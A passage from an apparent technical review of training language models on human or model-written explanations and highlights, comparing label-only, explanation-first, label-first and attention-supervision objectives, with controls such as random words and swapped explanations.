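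Shi and colleagues also varied the label's share of the Align loss. A share of one half gave the best average score at each of the three model sizes they tested. In the 7B model, though, a share of one quarter scored 88.09, slightly below label-only training, so even averaging the label and explanation losses separately doesn't guarantee a gain. With a share of zero, which amounts to explanation-first training, the 7B model practised reaching answers only through explanations. Little of that practice carried over when it had to answer directly, and it scored 64.06, barely more than before training.

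This is good evidence that the weight of the label matters. It doesn't fully isolate the effect, because Align also puts each example's label and explanation in the same batch, while Mix draws them at random.

### Why writing the explanation first hurt

Before training, writing an explanation first made almost no difference to the two smaller models and helped the 7B and 32B models by 1.2 and 1.8 points. After Align training, explaining first hurt every model, by 11.5 points in the smallest and 3.7 in the largest.

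To find out why, annotators examined cases in which the Align-trained 7B model was right when it answered directly and wrong when it explained first. Most of the errors came from misreading the text, and relatively few from bad logic. In one case, a man says his company finishes at 4:30 on Thursdays and 5:00 on other days, and that he isn't sure about weekend overtime. The question is when he finishes on Saturdays, and the right answer is "uncertain". The model reasoned that his doubt applied only to overtime, so a normal Saturday must end at 5:00 like any other day. The steps follow logically, but the model misread "other days" as including Saturday.

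Shi and colleagues conclude that such tasks usually depend on one or two key phrases, and that an explanation that goes through the whole text gives the model more chances to misread something. That is plausible for these models. But Qwen1.5 came out before developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, so the result is weak evidence about models like DeepSeek-R1.

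### Tasks the model has not practised

Explanations helped more on new tasks. To measure this, the researchers trained models on every task except the one being tested, with one run each. Across four tasks, Align beat label-only training by an average of 8.1 points in the 0.5B model, 4.2 in the 1.8B model and 1.1 in the 7B model.

The researchers stress that their Align-trained 7B model also beat an untrained 72B model on two of the four tasks. Most of the 7B model's improvement came from the labels. In reading comprehension, for example, it went from 72.2 to 80.8 with labels alone and to 81.4 with explanations, while the 72B model scored 80.0. The model tested on reading comprehension had also trained on reading comprehension with common sense, so the task was not entirely new to it.

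Annotators then judged the Align-trained 7B model's explanations roughly as good as Hunyuan-turbo's, even on tasks the 7B model had not trained on. This shows that a small model can learn to explain like its larger teacher model. Nobody compared either model's explanations with human ones.

### Targets, inputs and priors

It may seem odd that a model can learn to write thousands of sensible explanations and get no better at the task. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, offer a framework for thinking about this. Training looks for parameters θ that are probable given the inputs X and the labels Y:

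p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) × p(θ)

An explanation can enter this formula in three places. It can be a target that the model has to produce, like the labels in Y. It can be an input that the model receives along with X. Or it can shape the prior, p(θ), which gives some models more weight than others before any labels are considered. For instance, a developer might penalize a model for relying on words that no annotator highlighted. This method has had mixed results so far, according to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025).

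All the objectives above that use explanations treat them as targets. Explanation-first training also uses them as inputs, since the model generates its explanation first and conditions its answer on it. Hase and Bansal found no earlier study in which using written explanations as targets had improved accuracy. They suspected that large models often already have the information an explanation would provide, or can infer it from the labelled examples.

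They considered inputs more promising, but a developer can't ask a person to explain every new question, and an explanation written for that question might reveal the answer. Their solution was to look up explanations of earlier examples:

p(y | x) = sum over retrieved explanations e of p(y | x, e) × p(e | x)

One part of the system scores how relevant each stored explanation is to the new question, and another predicts the label from the question and the explanation. The final prediction weights each predicted label by the relevance of its explanation.

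To find out when this works, Hase and Bansal invented a task in which explanations matter. Each input is a list of 20 integers, such as one that starts 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40. The first number identifies a rule, here (80, 40, 17, 27), and the second determines which half of the rule applies. The label is 1 because the list has more 80s than 40s. A program wrote the explanations, which state the rule. There were 500 rules and 5,000 training examples, so a model saw ten examples of each rule. Without explanations, accuracy stayed below 65%. Ten times as much training data raised it to 87%, and retrieving explanations raised it above 98%.

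On real data with human-written explanations, the same method produced no gain that the researchers could distinguish from chance. They tested it on e-SNLI and two datasets about relations between people or things, such as who is married to whom. On the full e-SNLI dataset, accuracy went from 91.06% to 91.41%. On one of the relation datasets, doubling the number of labelled examples from 5,000 to 10,000 helped more than explanations did at any size.

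From the experiments with integers, Hase and Bansal derive six conditions for success. The most basic is that the model can work out something useful from the explanation and the question together that it could not get as easily from the question alone. The other five are about making retrieval work:

- Some easily recognized feature must link a new question to the right explanation. When the researchers removed the first number from each list, accuracy dropped from 98.6% to 54.7%.
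- Explanations of old examples must be relevant to new ones. "Not all babies are blonde", from e-SNLI, settles very few other questions.
- The model must be able to learn what the explanations mean. When an explanation gave only the two integers to count, without the rest of the rule, the model never learned to use it.
- The part that predicts labels must be reasonably good before the part that finds explanations starts to learn.
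- The part that finds explanations must also start from a reasonable level.

The first condition applies well beyond retrieval and is worth checking before paying for explanations. For example, a large model has already learned that blond hair isn't brown, but it can't have learned a company's unwritten rule for approving refunds, so explanations of refund decisions would teach it more.

In the shorter version of their paper, Hase and Bansal (2022) still saw little promise in using written explanations as training targets. The clearest successes they knew of used explanations as inputs, including explained examples in the prompt of a 280-billion-parameter model. They advised against ruling out the other uses, and later results with explanations as targets have been somewhat better.

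### What explanations do about shortcuts

The early case for using explanations as training targets was that a model that had to explain itself might stop using shortcuts. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu and colleagues found evidence for this by training a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It labeled 66 of the first 100 test examples correctly, but when they trained it to write explanations instead, only about 7 of the explanations were correct.

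Their accuracy results didn't support this. On the normal test set, a label-only network scored 84.01% and a label-first network scored 83.96%. Two explanation-first versions, in which a second network predicted the label from the explanation alone, scored 81.59% and 81.71%. These versions produced better explanations, however. The researchers checked 100 by hand and judged 50% and 64% correct, compared with 35% of the label-first network's explanations for examples it had labelled correctly. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset that the networks had not been trained on, adding explanations to label-first training raised accuracy only from 57.00% to 57.16%.

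Camburu and colleagues argued that the explanation-first versions deserve more trust because the label comes from the explanation. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, disagree. They point out that a network has to work out the correct answer before it can write an explanation of it. Explanations for different labels in e-SNLI also tend to follow different templates, so the second network can recognize the label from the form of the sentence and ignore its meaning. On this view, the first network picks the label, by shortcut or otherwise, and passes it on through the form of the explanation. Putting the explanation first therefore doesn't prove that its content determines the answer.

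Ordinary test sets rarely expose shortcuts, so Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) built some into the training data in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They picked 1,000 training examples from each of four datasets with human-written explanations, choosing them so that an irrelevant feature perfectly predicted the label. In one version, inputs longer than the median all had one label and shorter inputs all had the other. They trained GPT-3 either to give only the label or to write an explanation first, then tested it on data in which the feature no longer predicted the label.

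| Task | No shortcut: label-only | No shortcut: explanation-first | Shortcut: label-only | Shortcut: explanation-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence makes sense | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Is the claim true | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| Does the second sentence follow (e-SNLI) | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| Is the post offensive | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

The shortcut columns average over several planted features. Explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy when the label-only model had learned to rely on the planted feature. Otherwise, as in the task of choosing the sensible sentence, they had no effect or did slight harm.

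Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one shortcut in e-SNLI and found that explanations helped only when its correlation with the label exceeded about 0.8. Many real shortcuts are weaker than that. Without a planted shortcut, explanations lowered performance by less than 2 points on average for the largest GPT-3 model and by 13 for the smallest.

Explanations that GPT-3 wrote, starting from ten human examples, worked nearly as well. On the two tasks with the biggest gains, they added 8.3 and 10.1 points, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for the human ones. Even when the researchers shuffled explanations between examples with the same label, they gave about a quarter of the usual benefit. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving the model something else to learn, which makes it rely less on the shortcut. Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves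 Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, found that asking models to explain their answers improved results on inference questions designed to be difficult, and likewise attributed the gains to weaker superficial cues.

These results seem to contradict Hase and Bansal, who found that explanations could not steer a model away from a false feature that perfectly matched the true one. The reason may be that GPT-3 had already learned English, whereas Hase and Bansal's model had to learn from scratch what a string of five integers meant. If two features always agree, nothing in the data shows which of them the string refers to. Hase and Bansal anticipated this difference when they suggested that models would learn to interpret explanations during their general training on text.

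In the latest study of label-first training, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to judge whether a user's request to a chatbot is safe. People had assigned the labels, and the researchers derived a set of one-sentence reasons from the data. Training a model with LoRA to write the reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points. A sentence of the same length with no content did not improve accuracy, whereas in *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) even random words helped.

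Label-first training helped in Alderete and colleagues' study but lowered the score of Shi and colleagues' smallest model by 5 points. A likely reason is explanation length, because one sentence takes much less weight from the label than several paragraphs do. The studies also differ in language, task and model, so this remains a guess until someone varies only the length.

### Which objective for which task

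| Situation | Where to start | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying short texts with a model of 7 billion parameters or more | Label-only | Align may add a few tenths of a point |
| The same with a model under 2 billion parameters | Align | About 3 points, and more on new tasks |
| Problems that take several steps | Explanation-first | Slower answers, and early mistakes that carry forward |
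| Training data with a strong suspected shortcut | Explanation-first, in a large model | Large gains if the model relies on the shortcut, a loss of up to 4 points if it doesn't |
| A quick answer, with a reason on request | Align, or label-first with one-sentence reasons | A reason that may have nothing to do with the answer |

The recommendation to put the explanation first for multi-step problems is the most open to dispute. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wadhwa and colleagues in which putting the explanation after the label worked better on every model and dataset tested, though the explanations came from larger models. A model that answers first has to do the arithmetic in a problem like the baker's without writing anything down. If it can't do that reliably, explanation-first still seems the better starting point.

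Whatever the task, the developer should also train a label-only model with the same settings, as *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) does. That paper compares the two models on accuracy and on calibration, which is whether a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. The test data should include cases unlike the training data. On familiar requests, Alderete and colleagues' small models beat a much larger model that had not been trained for the task, but they flagged 27% to 66% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model.

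None of these scores measures whether a model reasons like a person. Align did best when the model answered without writing any reasoning, and the explanations behind its gains came from Hunyuan-turbo. Ludan and colleagues used human explanations, but they say they don't claim those explanations reveal how the model works. A developer who wants human-like reasoning, and not just better labels, should choose an objective that makes the model state its reasons, train it on reasons that people gave, and test the decisions and the reasons separately.

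## Checking whether the content of the explanations matters

A model trained on explanations can beat a label-only model without having learned anything from the reasons. In the baker example, adding "She only has 19 whole eggs left, which is one too few" to the label "no" gives the model a reason, but it also lengthens the target from one word to thirteen, so the model gets more training signal from each example. The extra words may also slow down memorization, because the model has to learn more than which label goes with which question. This would be a form of regularization, which means keeping a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

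If the explanation comes before the label, the model also does more computation before it answers, which can help even when the text means nothing. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of a set of small equation problems when it answered directly, and 61% when filler such as a row of dots came between the question and the answer.

A developer can separate these effects from the effect of the reasons by training another model on texts that resemble explanations but don't explain anything.

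### Random words in place of reasons

Researchers at Amazon ran such a test in *Regularization Through Reasoning*. Their models gave each conversation separate ratings from 1 to 5 for how natural the response sounds, how completely it covers the request and how well it stays on topic. The conversations came from six datasets, including chats with AI models, questions about Amazon products and dialogue from films. For each dataset, the researchers trained Mistral-7B with LoRA on 10,000 conversations and tested it on another 5,000.

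Three language models each rated every conversation using four different prompts and explained each rating. The researchers averaged the 12 ratings and had one of the models merge the 12 explanations into one. The training loss covered the rating and the explanation, while the test loss covered only the rating.

Explanations lowered the test loss in all 18 combinations of dataset and scale. The label-only models often got worse on test data after their first pass through the training data, a typical sign of memorization, while the loss of the explanation-trained models stayed level. The gains mostly carried over to unfamiliar data. On naturalness, explanations reduced the error in 38 of 42 pairings of a training set with a test set.

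Some early results suggested that not all of the gain came from the reasons. Texts explaining why a rater felt confident helped about as much as texts explaining the rating itself. Cutting the explanations to their first 25 to 50 words reduced the gain only slightly, perhaps because they tended to open with an overall verdict.

The researchers then combined conversations from all six datasets and replaced the explanations with random words in five ways. The table shows the mean squared error of the naturalness ratings, averaged over seven test sets, after one pass through the training data. The last column compares each improvement with the one from real explanations.

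| Text added to the rating | Error | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (label-only) | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Words drawn from all explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
| The same, drawing common words more often | 0.0160 | 35% |
| Words drawn from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 | 53% |
| The same, drawing common words more often | 0.0159 | 37% |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

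Adding dictionary words helped only slightly on average, and on some test sets it was no better than adding nothing. Adding words from the explanations produced between a third and a half of the gain, even though the words didn't form sentences. The researchers compare this to adding noise to pictures, which can make image classifiers more robust, and suggest that structured noise regularizes a language model similarly.

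That account seems incomplete. If the only benefit were to give the model something else to learn, dictionary words should work as well as any others. The models probably also learned from the vocabulary, for example that words like "robotic" and "repetitive" relate to naturalness. About half of the gain required real explanations, which might have helped because they were coherent sentences or because they fit the conversation. The study doesn't show which, because the researchers didn't try coherent explanations taken from other conversations.

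The main limitation is that models produced the ratings, so a lower loss mostly shows that the trained model predicts other models' ratings better. One of the three raters was itself a version of Mistral-7B. To check against human judgment, the researchers used 500 conversations on which two experts agreed perfectly. On these, explanations reduced the error from 0.0175 to 0.0117 for naturalness and from 0.0205 to 0.0152 for staying on topic, but only from 0.0151 to 0.0147 for completeness. Random words drawn from all the explanations reached 0.0118 for naturalness, almost the same as real explanations. The match may be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report the spread between runs and tests random words on only one of the three scales. It also doesn't state whether the explanation came before or after the rating, so extra computation remains a possible cause of the lower error.

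### Uncertainty inside the model

The Amazon researchers also looked for a difference in how the models reach their ratings. Mistral-7B processes text in 32 layers, one after another, and researchers can convert the output of any layer into probabilities for the next word. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all possible words)

If two words have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.33.

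Through layer 20, explanation training made almost no difference to entropy. In later layers, the explanation-trained models had higher entropy, with the widest gap at layer 31, but in the final layer they had slightly lower entropy in 16 of the 18 settings. The researchers take this to mean that these models consider more possibilities before they commit to an answer.

The measurement supports only the weaker conclusion that explanation training changes where in the network the prediction becomes definite. A model that has learned to write prose as well as ratings might keep more words as possible predictions for that reason alone. Measuring the models trained on random words would have helped test this, but the researchers report no such comparison.

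*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024), an earlier study, found roughly the opposite pattern in versions of GPT-2 trained to answer multiple-choice questions. On questions that all versions got right, the version trained to explain after answering usually gave the right label a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 on, while the label-only version didn't do so until layer 44. Explanations improved results in both studies, so neither pattern is clearly a sign of more careful reasoning.

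### Scrambled and swapped explanations

Wadhwa and colleagues also scrambled the word order of their explanations, which Mistral-7B-Instruct had written. The effect depended almost entirely on where the explanation stood. These are GPT-2's scores on a test of everyday knowledge, where label-only training gave 63.1%:

| Position of the explanation | Normal word order | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 67.2% | 34.6% |
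| After the label | 70.9% | 69.6% |

A model that explains before answering has to learn to write the scrambled text and then base its answer on it. Writing the text may be harder than using it. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave models ready-made explanations with the words in random order, and the models still did much better than with no explanation.

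The choice of words mattered even when they came after the label. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each explanation with the 15 words closest in meaning to the label, GPT-2 scored 63.8%, barely above label-only training. It scored 71.3% with the 15 words from the explanation that had most influenced another model's answer. As in the Amazon results, a model can learn from relevant words without a coherent argument.

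Swapping explanations between examples makes them irrelevant but, unlike scrambling, keeps each one coherent. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes. A standard search program produced a reasoning trace for each maze, listing the cells it considered on its way to the goal. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes to write a trace followed by a path. On new mazes of the same type, models trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, models trained on traces from unrelated mazes solved 83.3%, and models trained on the path alone solved 10.0%. Training on traces therefore raised accuracy by about 70 percentage points, whether or not the traces described the right maze.

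As the researchers swapped more of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can probably learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant but has more trouble with traces that are only sometimes relevant.

### Cases where content did matter

The evidence is less clear for ordinary questions. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used a set of rules to write traces that name the type of question and the relevant fact in a passage. They also made wrong versions, which name the wrong type and an irrelevant fact but still lead to the correct answer. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

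| Questions | Model | Label-only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events that overlap in time | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Simple reading puzzles | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

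Bhambri and colleagues emphasize that correct traces don't reliably improve answers. Training on correct traces beat label-only training in just two of the seven rows, but it beat training on wrong traces in four, by about 3 to 8 points. A comparison with label-only training alone would not have shown the difference between correct and wrong traces.

Coherence mattered a great deal in mathematics. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 long traces written by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They damaged the traces in various ways and averaged the results over four mathematics tests.

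| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Steps from other examples inserted throughout | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. That distinction is too simple, since inserting a step from another problem also makes the content wrong, and the model performed very badly when every digit was replaced, even though the steps stayed in order. The results show that a model can learn from traces with many errors as long as most of each trace still makes sense.

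The maze models gained from irrelevant traces, while the mathematics model got worse when its traces contained irrelevant steps. This may be because each swapped maze trace was complete and orderly, whereas the inserted steps jumbled the mathematics traces. Together with the scrambling results, this suggests that a model that explains before answering must be trained on text it can learn to write consistently, and that this may matter more than whether the text fits the question. The tasks and models also differ, so the contrast could have other causes.

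The damage from an edit also depends on the source of the traces. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), deleting random steps hurt far more with traces from gpt-oss-120b than with those from DeepSeek-R1, whose traces contain more redundant steps.

Models or programs wrote the explanations in all of these training experiments. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) swapped human explanations in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, but they did so in prompts with six solved examples, without training the model. On e-SNLI, accuracy was 10.6 points lower with mismatched explanations than with matching ones. On ECQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it was the same with both. Whether content matters can therefore vary between sets of human explanations, so developers have to test it on their own data.

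### Five models to train

A useful set of controls is five models trained on data that differ only in the text accompanying the label. In the baker example, the label is "no" in all five datasets.

| Training data | Text that accompanies "no" |
|---|---|
| Label-only | None |
| Random words | "lantern seldom brick orbit mild carve thirteen velvet under polite gravel hum" |
| Swapped explanation | "His last train leaves at nine, and the film ends at ten." |
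| Explanation for the wrong label | "She buys 24 eggs in all, which is four more than needed." |
| Correct explanation | "She only has 19 whole eggs left, which is one too few." |

The random words should have the same number of tokens as the real explanation. The Amazon results are also a reason to add a sixth model, trained on words drawn from the dataset's own explanations.

Swapped explanations should come from examples with the same label, so that they keep the wording typical of that label. The maze results are a reason to swap all of the explanations, not just some. The same people or model should write both the correct explanations and those for the wrong label, since a difference in style could otherwise affect the result.

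The developer should also remove any sentence that states the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a small Qwen model worked solutions to arithmetic problems and corrupted the last third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", but by only 4 points without that line. The model was responding mostly to the stated answer rather than to the reasoning. The same problem arises in training if a wrong explanation ends with "so the answer is yes".

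All five models need the same label position and the same weight on the label in the loss. The developer should use held-out data to decide when to stop training each model, because label-only models may reach their best result sooner. Stopping all five at the same late point would make explanations look more helpful than they are.

Researchers should train each model several times with different random seeds and test it against human labels. With 1,000 test questions and accuracies near 80%, the difference between two models has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so a two-point gap may be due to chance.

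The results in the next table are invented. They assume enough questions and repeated runs that a gap of two points is real.

| Case (invented) | Label-only | Random words | Swapped | Wrong label | Correct | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | Any extra text helps |
| B | 80 | 80 | 84 | 78 | 84 | The model learns wording typical of each label |
| C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 84 | 84 | Explanations help by mentioning the relevant facts |
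| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 75 | 84 | The reasons have to fit both the question and the label |
| E | 80 | 82 | 84 | 82 | 86 | Several causes contribute |
| F | 84 | 80 | 80 | 78 | 82 | Good reasons help, but longer targets do more harm |

In case A, the developer has no reason to pay for explanations. If the label comes before the extra text, additional computation can't be the cause of the improvement, which leaves regularization or the additional training signal. The developer can try standard regularization on the label-only model. If that model also reaches 84, the extra text is unnecessary.

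In Case B, the explanations themselves may contain shortcuts. If explanations for "no" often contain "too few", a model can learn this association without learning to count eggs. A test set with different wording would show whether the gain remains.

In case C, "She buys 24 eggs in all" helps even though it supports the wrong label, perhaps because it draws attention to the number of eggs and away from the price. Highlights might help as much for less money.

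Case D is the best evidence that the model learned from the reasons, but it doesn't show that the model's answers to new questions depend on the reasons it writes.

Case E is probably the most common in practice, and the Amazon results look somewhat like it. A reasonable first estimate credits two points of the six-point gain each to extra text, typical wording and reasons that fit the question. But this assumes that the effects add up, and real explanations might regularize a model more or less than random words do.

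In case F, the content of the explanations adds two to four points, but the longer target lowers the score by more than that. Someone who compared only the first and last models, without the other three, would miss the gain and conclude that explanations are useless. Before giving up on the explanations, the developer should shorten them or give the label more weight.

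## Training a model to rely on the words people mark

Unlike a written explanation, a highlight gives a model no new text to learn from, because it only picks out words already in the input. Most developers therefore train on highlights by adding a penalty to the loss that grows when the model seems to rely on words that people didn't mark.

Suppose a person labels a ten-word film review "negative" and marks four of the words: "The acting was **dull** and the plot **made no sense**." Researchers compute an attribution map for the model, which scores each word for its influence on the answer, and compare the map with the highlight:

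loss = label loss + λ × disagreement between the attribution map and the highlight

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much the disagreement counts. With λ at zero, this is label-only training.

### Attention and gradients

The most common attribution map uses attention. In BERT and similar models, each layer updates its representation of every word by mixing in information from other words. Attention weights are the shares in this mix, and they add up to 1. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights. BERT-type classifiers read the label off a special token that represents the whole text, so researchers usually take the weights that this token gives to each word. In the film review, they might look like this:

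| | The | acting | was | dull | and | the | plot | made | no | sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Each of the four marked words gets a weight of 0.25, for a total of 1, so that the two rows are comparable. The average absolute difference between the rows is 0.09. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9, its label loss is 0.11. The total loss is then 0.20 when λ is 1 and 1.01 when λ is 10. With λ at 10, most of the loss comes from the attention weights.

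A λ that works for one dataset can be useless for another. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, measured the squared-difference penalty for an untrained BERT. It was about 0.00002 on film snippets averaging 22 tokens and 0.0000008 on full reviews averaging 489, because each token's share of the attention shrinks as the text gets longer. With λ at 1, either penalty would be far too small to affect training.

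A gradient attribution measures how much the model's score for a label would change if the representation of a word changed slightly:

attribution of a word = |change in the label's score ÷ small change in the word|

Neither map necessarily shows what the model used. By BERT's later layers, the representation of "dull" also contains information from the words around it, so a large attention weight on "dull" may reflect something else, such as the punctuation. Information can also reach the answer through other heads and layers. Gradients account for the whole network, but they describe only the effects of small changes. If "dull" alone makes the model confident, a slight change to "sense" may have no effect, even though "sense" would have decided the answer if "dull" were missing. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in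 which many popular attribution maps failed basic checks.

### Changing the training inputs

Developers can also use highlights without any attribution map, by changing what the model reads. For example, they can add a copy of each review that contains only the marked words:

loss = label loss on the full text + λ × label loss on the marked words alone

The model now has to predict "negative" from "dull made no sense". A developer can also give it the remaining words, "The acting was and the plot", and train it to assign every label the same probability.

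A model trained with an attribution penalty can lower its loss by changing its attribution map and little else. Training on altered inputs requires the model to answer correctly from the marked words alone. It may still use a shortcut whenever the full text contains one, because nothing in the formula above prevents that.

### Four measures on one sentence

To score an attribution map, researchers often pick the words with the highest values. In the example these are "dull", "plot" and "sense", two of which are among the four the person marked. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the full review, 0.60 without these three words, and 0.85 with only these three.

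| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 2 × 2 shared words ÷ (3 + 4 chosen words) | 0.57 |
| Intersection over union | 2 shared words ÷ 5 words chosen by either | 0.40 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.90 − 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency | 0.90 − 0.85 | 0.05 |

Token F1 and intersection over union measure plausibility. Token F1 balances precision, the share of the model's words that the person marked (2 of 3), against recall, the share of the person's words that the model found (2 of 4). Many papers report an "IoU F1", which counts a highlight as matched only if intersection over union exceeds 0.5. The model in the example would get no credit for this sentence, because it and the person share only 2 of the 5 words that either picked. If the model also picked "no", they would share 3 of 5 and the highlight would count as matched.

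Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are meant to measure faithfulness. High comprehensiveness means the model's confidence drops when the chosen words are removed. Low sufficiency is the good result, despite its name, because it means the model is nearly as confident with only the chosen words. It can be negative if the other words were making the model less sure. Both measures have a weakness because deleting words leaves fragments like "The acting was and the made no". A model may become less confident because the text is strange, whether or not it needed the missing words.

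### Agreement without more reliance

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), human judges found that a text classifier's explanations supported its decisions better when its attention had been trained on human highlights. Their judgments don't show whether the highlighted words influenced those decisions more.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, measured both. They trained BERT on a collection of 20,148 English posts labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. People had marked the decisive words in the offensive and hateful posts, and the researchers kept words that at least half of the annotators marked, which discards minority reasons. The penalty was the squared difference between the highlight and the weights of a single attention head. They varied λ, which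 they call α, from 0 to 100:

| λ | Classification F1 | Token F1 | IoU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | 0.122 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.540 | 0.397 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.619 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.537 |
| 100 | 0.694 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

Even a very small λ produced most of the agreement, while classification hardly changed. Eilertsen and colleagues see this as good news because the explanations improve without reducing accuracy. We would also expect this result if the head had learned to reproduce the highlights while the rest of the model worked much as before. The penalty applied to only one of BERT's 144 heads. When the researchers tried each of the 12 heads in the same layer, all learned the highlights about equally well.

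The faithfulness scores are mixed. With λ at 10, comprehensiveness was 0.417, compared with 0.447 for a BERT trained without attention supervision. The 0.447 comes from an earlier study, so such a small gap may not be meaningful, but comprehensiveness did not improve even though IoU F1 was four times as high (0.539 against 0.130). Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013.

On a collection of 7,000 Portuguese posts, the supervised attention matched human highlights slightly better than SHAP and LIME did on a Portuguese BERT trained without highlights. SHAP and LIME estimate a word's influence by hiding parts of the input and watching the output. But comprehensiveness, which measures how much deleting the chosen words affects the model, was only 0.454 for the supervised attention, compared with 0.846 for SHAP and 0.909 for LIME.

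In at least one case, the model's predicted probabilities also changed with the penalty. An English post compared letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. After ordinary training, the model gave the annotators' label, "hate speech", a probability of 7%. With the penalty, its attention moved to the words of the comparison and the probability rose to 39%, although it still chose "offensive".

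Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether a model can satisfy the penalty without relying more on the marked words. They trained classifiers on film review snippets, with highlights that an algorithm had derived from people's sentiment ratings of single phrases. They then compared the highlights with several attribution maps, most of which the penalty had not targeted. Each score below is the percent chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would score 50.

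| Attribution map | No penalty | Penalty on top-layer attention | All-layer attention forced to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention combined across all layers | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

ALTI and DecompX trace how information flows through all the layers. With the usual penalty, the map the researchers trained improved greatly, while the others barely changed. Below the top layer, attention agreed with the highlights no better than before. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model still uses unmarked words in the lower layers, which the penalty doesn't cover.

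The last column shows that a model can be made to rely more on marked words. Ferreira and colleagues did this by requiring the attention combined across all layers to stay close to the highlight. This changed all the other maps too, but the classifier's F1 fell by 2 to 2.5 points on Yelp, IMDb and Amazon reviews, which it had not trained on. The ordinary penalty on top-layer attention, which had barely changed the other maps, raised F1 on such reviews by 0.2 to 2.1 points, mostly because fewer of the 15 random seeds produced bad runs.

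### Random words as highlights

If the penalty helps without making the model rely on the marked words, marking other words might help just as much. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this on sentiment, hate speech and stance (whether a text is for or against something). They trained BERT and a newer model, DeBERTa, with five versions of the penalty. Each time, they compared human highlights with the same number of words chosen at random, from the unmarked words where possible.

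The random words often worked about as well as the human highlights. For example, BERT trained on 500 film reviews using labels alone scored an F1 of 0.53 on Yelp reviews of local businesses. One version of the penalty raised the score to 0.80 with human highlights and 0.78 with random words. With all 1,472 training reviews, label-only training reached 0.79, and neither kind of highlight added more than 0.01. Each score is an average of only three runs, and the label-only runs on 500 reviews varied widely.

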